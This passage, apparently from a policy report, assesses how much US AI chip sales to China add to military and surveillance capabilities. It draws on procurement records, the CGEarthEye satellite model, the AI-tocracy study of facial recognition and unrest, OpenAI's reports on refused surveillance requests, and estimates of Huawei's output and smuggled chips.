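|---|---|---|
| Division of the Cyberspace Force | Four servers with A100s, to run hashcat | Part of the PLA |
| National University of Defense Technology | Cluster of 474 computers | Part of the PLA |
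| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Two H200s, plus rented servers | Conducts research related to military aircraft and missiles |
| National Supercomputing Center in Jinan | "One batch" of graphics cards and desktop computers | On the Entity List since 2021 |
| Peking University Health Science Centre | Networking equipment for medical AI | Indirect ties to the defence industry |

The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), a list of Chinese purchases compiled by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, describes a purchase by Peking University. The equipment can link AI chips in a powerful cluster, and the university has some connection with the defence industry. But the stated purpose is medical, and nearly every large research university has some connection with its country's defence industry, so this kind of evidence would also implicate many American universities.

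*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Several, but not all, of the buyers had close links with the defence industry or military research. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, and Wuhan University of Technology bought a server with an H100 and, separately, four A100s. The records show that Chinese universities can get restricted chips, but not what proportion of those chips goes to military research, because Reuters was looking specifically for restricted chips.

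A buyer's name can also make a small purchase sound large. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found a June 2026 award worth 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) for an unstated number of RTX 5090s, graphics cards sold mainly for games, and DGX Sparks, desktop computers for AI developers. At launch prices of about $2,000 per card and $4,000 per computer, the award would have bought about three of each.

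The notice does not specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a licence for China, or a slower one that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Because the centre is on the Entity List, either version is a problem for American export enforcement. The purchase is almost irrelevant to military uplift, because a few desktop machines add very little to a national supercomputing centre.

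### Two chips at a management school

Northwestern Polytechnical University's two Nvidia H200 chips have become a prominent example in the Nvidia dispute. Baptista reports that, according to a procurement record dated 21 October 2026 on the university's website, its management school bought them from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000).

The request and the award are well supported because the university published the record itself. Delivery is likely, since Chinese law requires purchasing agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, but a capable supplier may still fail to deliver. An acceptance certificate would confirm delivery.

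How the school would use the chips is much less certain. Two H200s can run the 70-billion-parameter model from the headquarters example, so the school could use them to study military logistics, model supermarket supply chains or give students a private chatbot. The two chips could not train a frontier model, because repeating DeepSeek-V3's training would take them about 160 years.

Whether the purchase should make anyone more confident of a military purpose depends on how often universities without one buy the same thing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the school does military AI work. Suppose also that 60 percent of schools doing such work buy chips like these, and so do 50 percent of the others. Learning of the purchase should then raise the analyst's estimate only to 34 percent:

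(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

The percentages are invented, but the purchases at Shenzhen and Wuhan suggest that the two rates are fairly close. The record contains nothing about effects on military performance.

The record points to a gap in export controls. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001, so if the chips arrived, the controls failed to keep them from a listed buyer. It doesn't show who broke the rules or whether Nvidia could have known.

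The university's rental contracts attracted less attention but are more informative. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, for a combined 882,700 yuan, almost exactly what the management school paid for its two chips. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the school received about 82,000 chip-hours. Two H200s would take more than four and a half years to provide that much computing time.

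These contracts also specify the workload, which includes fine-tuning AI models (training existing models further for particular tasks) and reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error). A cybersecurity school might do this work to attack networks or to defend them, and the contract descriptions don't show which. In April another institute, apparently at the same university, paid for computing on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers run such simulations for missiles, but also for bridges and wind turbines.

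A researcher could learn more by searching the technical literature for papers related to these contracts, since papers often give hardware details that procurement notices omit. A paper that lists a military sponsor, names the rented hardware and reports results would be evidence of use, and perhaps of better performance.

### The satellite model and the attacks by Iran

On 3 December 2026, CNBC linked a model trained on Nvidia chips to a satellite that Iran had reportedly used to watch American bases. Senator Banks raised the report with Huang at a hearing the same day, and *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen, 2026) summarises it. The case seems to connect a chip to an attack on American forces through a series of steps, some with far better evidence than others.

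The best evidence is a paper by the Chinese developers, most of whom work at Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which operates the Jilin-1 network of commercial satellites. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a family of image models on 15 million pictures, each at a resolution of 0.75 metres. The developers trained the models, without human labels, to recognise that cropped or recoloured pictures, and pictures from different seasons, could show the same place. Users can then adapt the models with a smaller set of labelled examples to recognise objects or detect changes.

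Yi and colleagues used 16 Nvidia A800s for 150 days, or 57,600 chip-hours. That is about 2 percent of the chip-hours DeepSeek-V3 needed, and the A800s were slower than the chips used for DeepSeek-V3. Their paper lists national-security surveillance among the satellites' existing uses, so the evidence of military relevance comes from the paper itself.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chang Guang trained the models on Nvidia chips | The developers' own paper | Established |
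| Someone exported the chips illegally | None, since the purchase date is unknown | Not established |
| Iran's Revolutionary Guard acquired a satellite from the network | A Financial Times report based on Iranian military documents | Reported, but China denies the report |
| Iran used the satellite to watch American bases | The same newspaper's report | Reported |
| The models analysed images of those bases | None made public | Not established |
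| The models made the attacks more effective | None made public | Not established |

The dates don't show whether anyone broke export rules. Nvidia could sell A800s to China for about a year before the October 2023 controls. The training images cover all four quarters of 2023, so the full training run must have come after the controls. But Chang Guang could have bought the chips earlier. Nvidia told CNBC that it had followed American rules when supplying processors to Chinese customers.

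The paper came out in July 2025, so the models also existed in time for the war, and the claim at least passes the timing test that the Toshiba story failed. But The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records do not establish that Iran used the model in the operation, and Stephen reports that CNBC itself called this unclear. In May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying satellite images that supported Iranian military operations, but a customer can use such images without the company's AI.

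Even proof that Iran used the models would not show how much they helped. Yi and colleagues report that their models beat other image models on ten public sets of test pictures. Those results don't show that the models are better at finding worthwhile targets at an American base, which is the task that matters here. Large bases don't move, and a trained analyst can inspect a few pictures of one by eye. The models would be more useful for tracking aircraft and vehicles across hundreds of pictures a day.

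Iran also would not have needed restricted chips to run them. The largest model has 1.1 billion parameters and takes up about 2.2 GB at 16-bit precision, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card. The most direct evidence would be the software and logs from the ground station that processed the satellite's images. From these, an analyst could tell whether the models ran at all, which images they marked, and whether anyone chose a target from the results.

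## How is a surveillance advantage assessed?

A surveillance service uses AI mainly on people its own state governs, and on some critics abroad, rather than on an armed opponent. It aims to control these people by finding them, predicting what they will do and discouraging them from doing it. Some obstacles that limit an army's gains matter less here, because nobody jams the cameras and the police can order phone companies and railways to hand over their data.

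Flagging the wrong person on camera also harms the state less than wasting a missile on the wrong target, because most of the harm falls on the person flagged. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, includes an interview with an engineer who had worked for the government of Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. He said that officials would rather seize thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. An inaccurate system can therefore still increase control, especially if people stay at home because they believe it works.

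### Outcomes that can be counted

| Outcome | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People in a database, or cameras linked to recognition software | Many cameras record pictures that nobody analyses |
| Accuracy | Share of alerts that name the right person | Tests on clear photographs flatter the software |
| Staff time | Hours per case, or posts checked per reviewer | The agency may use the time to watch more people |
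| Unrest | Protests, compared with similar places without the tool | Censors may hide some protests |
| Detentions | People detained after an alert | The police may have a quota to fill anyway |

Coverage is the easiest outcome to exaggerate. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) cites an estimate of 700 million facial recognition cameras in China. Kang reports about one camera for every two people, which is also about 700 million, but Kang's figure covers cameras of every kind. Both figures can be right only if nearly every camera recognises faces, which is unlikely.

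Recognising a face takes little computing. A neural network turns the face into a list of several hundred numbers, and the computer looks for the most similar list in its database. A large network needs roughly 24 billion operations per face, so one H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could process about 4,000 faces a second. That is enough for 4,000 cameras if each captures one new face every second. At that rate, all 700 million cameras would need about 170,000 H100s, but small chips in cameras and police stations can share the work, so even an enormous surveillance system can be built without restricted chips.

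The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare the wanted people are. Suppose cameras check a million people a day, and 100 of them are on a blacklist. Software that recognises 95 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else produces 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Police who check identity cards before acting still gain a lot, because they stop about 1,100 people instead of a million. If they detain everyone flagged, they will detain more than ten people by mistake for each wanted person.

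### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI changes an outcome comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economic study of Chinese prefectures, which are administrative areas usually centred on a city. The study combines 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a global news database, with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Beraja and colleagues identified 28,023 of these contracts as being between facial recognition companies and the police or other public-security agencies.

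The police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI could make it look as if AI caused unrest. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread), its AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather. Storms and rain affect whether people gather, and the police do not control them. The researchers took 18 weather variables, combined them with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and let an algorithm select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places where the police had already bought more AI:

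unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (AI × weather) + controls

All three quantities are in standard deviations. In the baseline estimate, β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI cuts the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. Prefectures that had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras had a larger reduction, about 60 percent, while cameras alone had no clear effect. This suggests that the software mattered, not just the visible presence of cameras.

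The size of the effect is very uncertain. The standard error of β₃ is 0.115, which gives a 95 percent interval from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. In average weather, extra AI made practically no difference to unrest.

Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random. A police chief who buys AI may also recruit informers or pay off people with grievances. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect. This check is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for those bodies was −0.04, and if it is roughly independent of the police estimate, the gap between the two is 0.18 with a standard error of about 0.12, which is not significant either. Controlling for past police hiring left the main result almost unchanged, which is more reassuring.

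The measure of unrest also has limits. Only about one in four recorded events was a protest, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Prefectures averaged 2.4 events per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few prefectures with very many events may strongly influence the result. A city with better surveillance might also be better at keeping protests out of the news, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors usually allow reports of local unrest.

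They also found that buying AI led police departments to hire fewer people in the following year and to place a larger share of the new recruits at desks rather than on patrol.

These results concern facial recognition as a whole, not American chips. The suppliers were Chinese companies, though Kang reports that Nvidia and Intel worked with the three biggest Chinese surveillance companies until the United States imposed sanctions. Slower chips would probably have been good enough for matching faces, but training the recognition networks in those years would have been harder without Nvidia. The purchases also strengthened domestic suppliers. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had released about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have.

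### American products in Xinjiang

The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, in Xinjiang's capital, became the best-known case in 2020. According to a New York Times article reposted by Low (2020), it had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016 and could watch more footage in a day than one person could in a year. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 365 cameras record a year of footage every day. But the centre was powerful. A congressional letter to Intel, published by Vote Smart (2020), described it as the world's 135th most powerful supercomputer and linked it to "predictive policing", the use of data to pick out people who might commit crimes or protest.

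American chips probably added a lot to China's surveillance at the time. Brookings (2020) judged that China had no viable homegrown alternative to the chips and storage that Western companies were selling for surveillance. China has since developed several, so the case is poor evidence of what an American chip would add today.

The CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, wrote to Huang about the centre that December. Intel and Nvidia had sold their chips to Sugon, the Chinese company that built it, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada considered it unclear whether they knew the purpose. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* describes at least eight police projects that required the two companies' chips for software to detect Uyghurs. Nvidia did not reply. Intel condemned this use of its chips, and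 said that it had not known about it and could not always control where the chips went.

IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance equipment, found Nvidia chips in a contract for a county in Hainan province. Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance* values the contract at $6 million. Nvidia responded that it could not control used chips that "resurface on the secondary market", according to Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*. This may be true, but it only addresses who sold the chips, so it doesn't help assess what they added to surveillance.

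American software may have mattered more than the chips. Kang found that a Shanghai company called Landasoft had sold IBM's i2, a program for finding connections between people, to Chinese police. Landasoft then copied it to make its own product, which powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang's system for deciding whom to investigate. IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, stopped sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015, and has no record of i2 going to Xinjiang's police. Even if IBM is right, Landasoft still had its copy after IBM cut ties. Access to a foreign tool can permanently raise the baseline, so a later ban may have little effect even if the original sale had a large one.

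Engineers also told Kang that foreign server and database software was irreplaceable, partly for its performance and partly because the existing systems were American. The second reason is the difficulty of switching, which decreases over time, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of these products.

In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. This number measures use rather than uplift, because Xinjiang's officials had arrest quotas to meet, and the region had recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts. Without the software, they would probably still have detained many people, but chosen more of them through informers and house visits. The software may have changed who went to the camps more than how many people did. Comparing counties that had similar quotas but received the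 software at different times could help separate the two effects.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that it makes no surveillance systems or software, does not work with Chinese police, and did not design its H20 chip for police surveillance. In 2022 it had advertised that two Chinese surveillance companies used its chips, but it said those relationships had ended. These statements do not rule out police use through other sellers, and Kang found recent purchase records in which Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to policing systems. The Xinjiang government says it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

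A newer case involves much weaker chips. In October 2024, a vocational school in Xinjiang signed a contract for a surveillance system worth 796,900 yuan (about $113,000). Kondi, who found the contract for C4ADS, says 15 face scanners from the Chinese company Hikvision control access to the canteen and other buildings and send an alert when a student breaks curfew. Ten desktop computers with Nvidia's RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card for video games, process the data. The card's total processing performance is about 1,400, less than a tenth of the H200's, and it needs no special licence.

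C4ADS (2026) calls this a critical gap in export controls. The controls don't cover such cards, but the cards add very little. Each scanner holds up to 50,000 faces and identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds, so the scanners may do most of the recognition themselves. Searching 50,000 faces takes about 50 million operations, which an ordinary processor can finish in a few milliseconds.

At the other extreme, RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report of plans for data centres in western China. About 70 percent of the computing power, or around 80,000 H100s and H200s, would be in one compound in Xinjiang. By the estimate above, those chips could recognise faces from some 320 million cameras, in a region of about 26 million people. If the compound is built as planned, most of its computing will almost certainly go to other work, such as training models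 for customers elsewhere.

### Language models in censorship and monitoring

Language models let a state analyse what people write as well as where they go. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper for them to obey the law. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors suggest that people still have to make the harder political and cultural judgements, so the software saves staff time but does not replace the staff.

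A foreign model may be worse for this work than a Chinese one. Chinese rules already require developers to train and test their models for political acceptability. When the institute's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about Xinjiang, the model described people with signs bearing "incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). An American model would need retraining to do the same.

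Foreign technology could more plausibly improve surveillance in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot monitor Uyghur or Tibetan well, because the markets are too small to give companies much reason to try. The Chinese state is paying for specialised models instead. The domestic baseline is low, but American companies have just as little commercial reason to serve these languages.

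OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) gives direct evidence of people seeking American help. It describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool to find calls for protests on foreign social media. The tool did not run on OpenAI's models. Its code most often named an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama, which takes up 4 GB at 4-bit precision, so it fits on a graphics card like the school's. eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”* reports that Meta did not confirm that its model was involved. Llama probably added little, since Alibaba's Qwen models come in similar sizes and the same user was already working with Qwen.

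OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more banned users. One wanted project plans for a social media "probe". The other, probably linked to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghur-related travellers. ChatGPT helped with documents in both cases but did none of the monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built or used either system, so it can document only some saved office work.

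OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an accidental test of the baseline. In October 2025 a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models run on local machines. The refusal did not stop the campaign, though nobody knows whether ChatGPT's help would have improved it. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew no response, and the most popular image on one site had 108 views.

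OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later request that got slightly further. A user asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", a police term for people on a watch list. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data but nothing on collecting it. OpenAI does not know why these users chose an American model.

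OpenAI sees only its own accounts, so an agency that uses only Chinese models never appears in its reports. The company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work and that its own approach, which it calls "democratic AI", needs support. Still, it reported refusals that achieved little, which makes its safeguards look less effective.

### Human rights in export review

Export rules have separate tests for repression. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States banned exports of police equipment to China, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products. In 2019 BIS put Hikvision and several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Since 2020 it has also considered human rights when reviewing almost any licence application, not just those for police equipment.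 The listing may have raised costs for iFlytek, one of the companies on it, but according to Ryan and colleagues the company was still a major supplier of language-model systems to China's police and courts in 2025.

The European Union's 2021 regulation allows authorities to require a licence to export unlisted surveillance goods that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who know of such a use must report it. But the rule covers only goods specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems, which excludes general-purpose AI chips and openly installed cameras, such as one above a school canteen.

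The American military end-use rules, described earlier, include national police and intelligence agencies but can miss many other surveillance buyers, such as schools, phone companies and city management offices, which are not obviously military. Beraja and colleagues had to include "smart city" offices to count public-security buyers fully. The rules also define military use mainly by its connection with weapons, so they may not cover surveillance tools that have no such connection, such as a curfew alarm.

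Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argues that controls have failed to deal with cloud computing and other digital services. Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2018. Amazon says Landasoft used its services only briefly and very little, and not for the software behind the crackdown. The November 2026 rule on rented computing might not cover a similar customer today, because software that monitors social media can run on one graphics card, far below the rule's limit.

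C4ADS wants mandatory checks after delivery for dual-use exports to regions with documented atrocities. Inspectors could check servers in a data centre, but they could hardly check gaming cards that a contractor can buy in any Chinese city.

Human-rights tests also differ from uplift assessments because they consider whether a product would contribute to abuse, and a seller can contribute even if the buyer had an equally good substitute. An official could consistently believe that Nvidia's cards gave the school in Xinjiang almost no uplift and that nobody should have sold them to it. Refusing the sale would keep an American company out of the abuse, though the school would still scan students at the canteen door.

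## Would the military have had the capability anyway?

Whether American chips give China's military any uplift depends on how much computing power China would have without further American sales. An exact estimate hardly matters for small jobs, because an army can afford to buy the chips unofficially. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s could have bought two of these servers for a little over $1.7 million. The national total matters for the largest jobs, such as training a frontier model or running a million cyber agents.

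### Counting China's chips

The baseline has to include chips made in China, chips legally imported in earlier years, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all four in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate | 90% range |
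|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese companies' work requires. But the agreement depends on the article's assumption that the chips run at 20 percent of their capacity on average. The work itself needed only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of 2.8 million at 20 percent of capacity but 1.4 million at 40 percent.

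The estimate of China's baseline also depends on the unit used to count chips. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. These equal only 224,000 H100s in computing power, but about 1.25 million H200s in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running a language model. China's baseline is therefore much stronger for running models than for training them.

Weak software lowers the baseline for training further. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76 percent of the H100's processing performance on paper, but McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60 percent as well. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for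 Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. However, software can improve faster than factories, so this disadvantage may shrink quickly.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's existing chips may be unused, often in badly run data centres owned by state companies. If the PLA could take over such a data centre and run it properly, it would have a large substitute for new American chips. But if the machines are too unreliable to run models at scale, they add little to the capability the PLA would have without new American chips.

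### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but published estimates of its output vary widely. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips, which AI Frontiers attributes to the US Commerce Secretary, to 805,000, which The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* attributes to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Estimates for 2026 vary even more. The table converts each estimate into H200s using the TPP figures in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, 12,032 for the 910C and 15,840 for the H200. One 910C therefore counts as 0.76 of an H200, and Huawei's newer Ascend 950 counts as about half of one. Two of the estimates come from *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, and the highest comes from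 Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*.

| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, cited by CNAS | 300,000 910Cs | 228,000 |
| Bloomberg, cited by CNAS | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds | about 556,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips, half of them 910Cs | about 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips of several kinds | 880,000 |
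| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips, half of them 910Cs | about 1.3 million |
| US officials, cited by Tom's Hardware | "A few million" 910Cs | 2.3 million, if they meant three million |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two processor dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for at most 800,000 910Cs. That total includes dies Huawei already had in inventory, so it overstates what Chinese factories could make in a year.

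Foreign parts also cause confusion about China's chip supply. Huawei got around export controls to obtain about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It also used South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. An estimate of what China had in 2025 should include chips made with these parts, but an estimate of what it can keep producing should exclude most of them, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026.

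Memory also explains much of the gap between the lower estimates and Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would soon be able to make enough dies, and that HBM would limit output instead. Epoch AI agrees that HBM is scarce, but finds that Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 to use slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity. It estimates that Huawei will produce 750,000 of these chips in 2026, equal to about 375,000 H200s. Without them, Epoch AI's total would be about 505,000, slightly below Bloomberg's. An estimate of the baseline can easily be too low if it assumes that the other country will keep building the same product when it could build a worse one.

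Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. At the average performance ChinaTalk gives for Cambricon's existing chips, that many would equal about 130,000 H200s, but Cambricon needs the same scarce memory and factory capacity as Huawei.

The American government's estimates of Huawei's output deserve particular caution. In June 2025, when a low number suggested that export controls were working, it said Huawei would make only 200,000 chips that year. By December, when the White House was explaining why it would allow H200 sales, officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei could make a few million in 2026. Output can grow quickly, but Epoch AI estimates only 1.5 million chips for 2026, many of them weaker than the 910C.

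### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first adds up alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each.

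The answer depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators detect. For every 100,000 H100-equivalents they find, the true total is a million if they detect 10 percent of the trade and 125,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI treats both rates as plausible. ChinaTalk's lower median, 452,000, is based on about a fifth fewer chips and assumes that fewer of them were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. Both estimates draw on earlier work by CNAS, so they are not independent. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips.

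Smuggled chips may matter more to the PLA than their share suggests, since a buyer on the Entity List can get them. Nvidia won't service them, which makes them harder to use in very large clusters, but this is a minor problem for the few dozen chips that most known PLA requests involve.

Rented chips are the largest part of ChinaTalk's total, and Chinese companies could in principle rent many more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide. The PLA would be reckless to process secret data in a foreign data centre, but a civilian laboratory can train a model there and bring the weights back to China. ChinaTalk doubts that distant data centres are useful for large-scale training because signals take time to travel to and from China. This objection seems weak, since most of the data exchanged during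 training passes between chips in the same data centre.

The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for large chip rentals by Chinese companies. If it works, it will shrink the baseline of computing power available without chip sales and make each H200 sold to China more valuable. Officials will underestimate the combined effect of chip sales and rentals if they estimate each separately while assuming that the other remains available.

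### What 890,000 H200s would add

The figure of 890,000 H200s that IAPS uses for the January 2026 cap matches a calculation by CNAS. American and other customers had bought about 2 million H200s, plus AMD chips equal to another 97,000. CNAS assumed that 85 percent of these were in the United States, and the rule allows exports of half that number:

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000

The estimate of 2 million H200s is uncertain because the underlying data combine H100s and H200s. CNAS also calculated that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials licensed every type of chip eligible under the rule.

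Actual sales were much smaller. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, then said the company was no longer shipping Hopper products to China and did not explain why.

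Nvidia did not publish the number of chips, but it can be roughly estimated from their price. IAPS's *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimated that the government's 25 percent fee would raise $6.5 billion, which implies $26 billion in sales. If that estimate assumed sales of 890,000 chips, each would cost about $29,000, and $2.4 billion would buy about 82,000. At $40,000 each, it would buy 60,000.

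Chinese policy may have limited sales more than the American cap did. Officials in Beijing reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The next table shows how much computing power each quantity would add to different baselines.

| Baseline | Full cap: 890,000 | Beijing's reported limit: 200,000 | Recorded sales: about 82,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, lowest estimate (228,000) | +390% | +88% | +36% |
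| China's 2026 output, CNAS's average (390,000) | +228% | +51% | +21% |
| Huawei's 2026 output, Epoch AI (880,000) | +101% | +23% | +9% |
| Huawei's 2026 output, US officials (2.28 million) | +39% | +9% | +4% |
| Chips in China at the end of 2025, plus Epoch AI's 2026 output (2.7 million) | +33% | +7% | +3% |
| The same, plus rented chips (3.7 million) | +24% | +5% | +2% |

The same sales policy can therefore look enormous or trivial, depending on the baseline. One year's output, which IAPS apparently used, is a fair baseline for new supply. But China also has chips from earlier years, so the last two rows are a better guide to what a Chinese laboratory or the PLA could do in 2026.

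Switching the unit to memory bandwidth changes the result less here than it did for the H20. The mix of chips in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output would equal about 800,000 H200s instead of 880,000, and the full cap would add 111 percent instead of 101. Software matters more, because the full cap would add about 128 percent if Huawei's chips performed a fifth worse than their ratings, as DeepSeek's test of the 910C suggests. The net gain would be smaller if legal sales replaced some smuggling, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted its ban on the H20. If every ten licensed H200s replaced two smuggled ones, the 82,000 would add the equivalent of only about 66,000.

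The largest uncertainty may be where the chips are. The Reuters report that gave the grey-market prices also cited sources who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At $29,000 each, they would be worth more than $17 billion, seven times what Nvidia recorded for the quarter. Sales from the previous quarter don't explain the difference, since The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) puts them at less than 1 percent of $89 billion, or fewer than about 31,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in another region or not recorded them yet, or Reuters' sources may be wrong. If all 600,000 entered China, they would add 68 percent to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's annual output.

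Forecasts of the danger were too high, at least for 2026. McGuire, writing before the January rule, considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported three million H200s to China that year. Recorded sales in the two quarters suggest that it sold at most about 113,000. That is also far below the nearly one million advanced chips that Senator Warren said Nvidia had sold to China, so her count must include other models or undelivered chips, or be too high.

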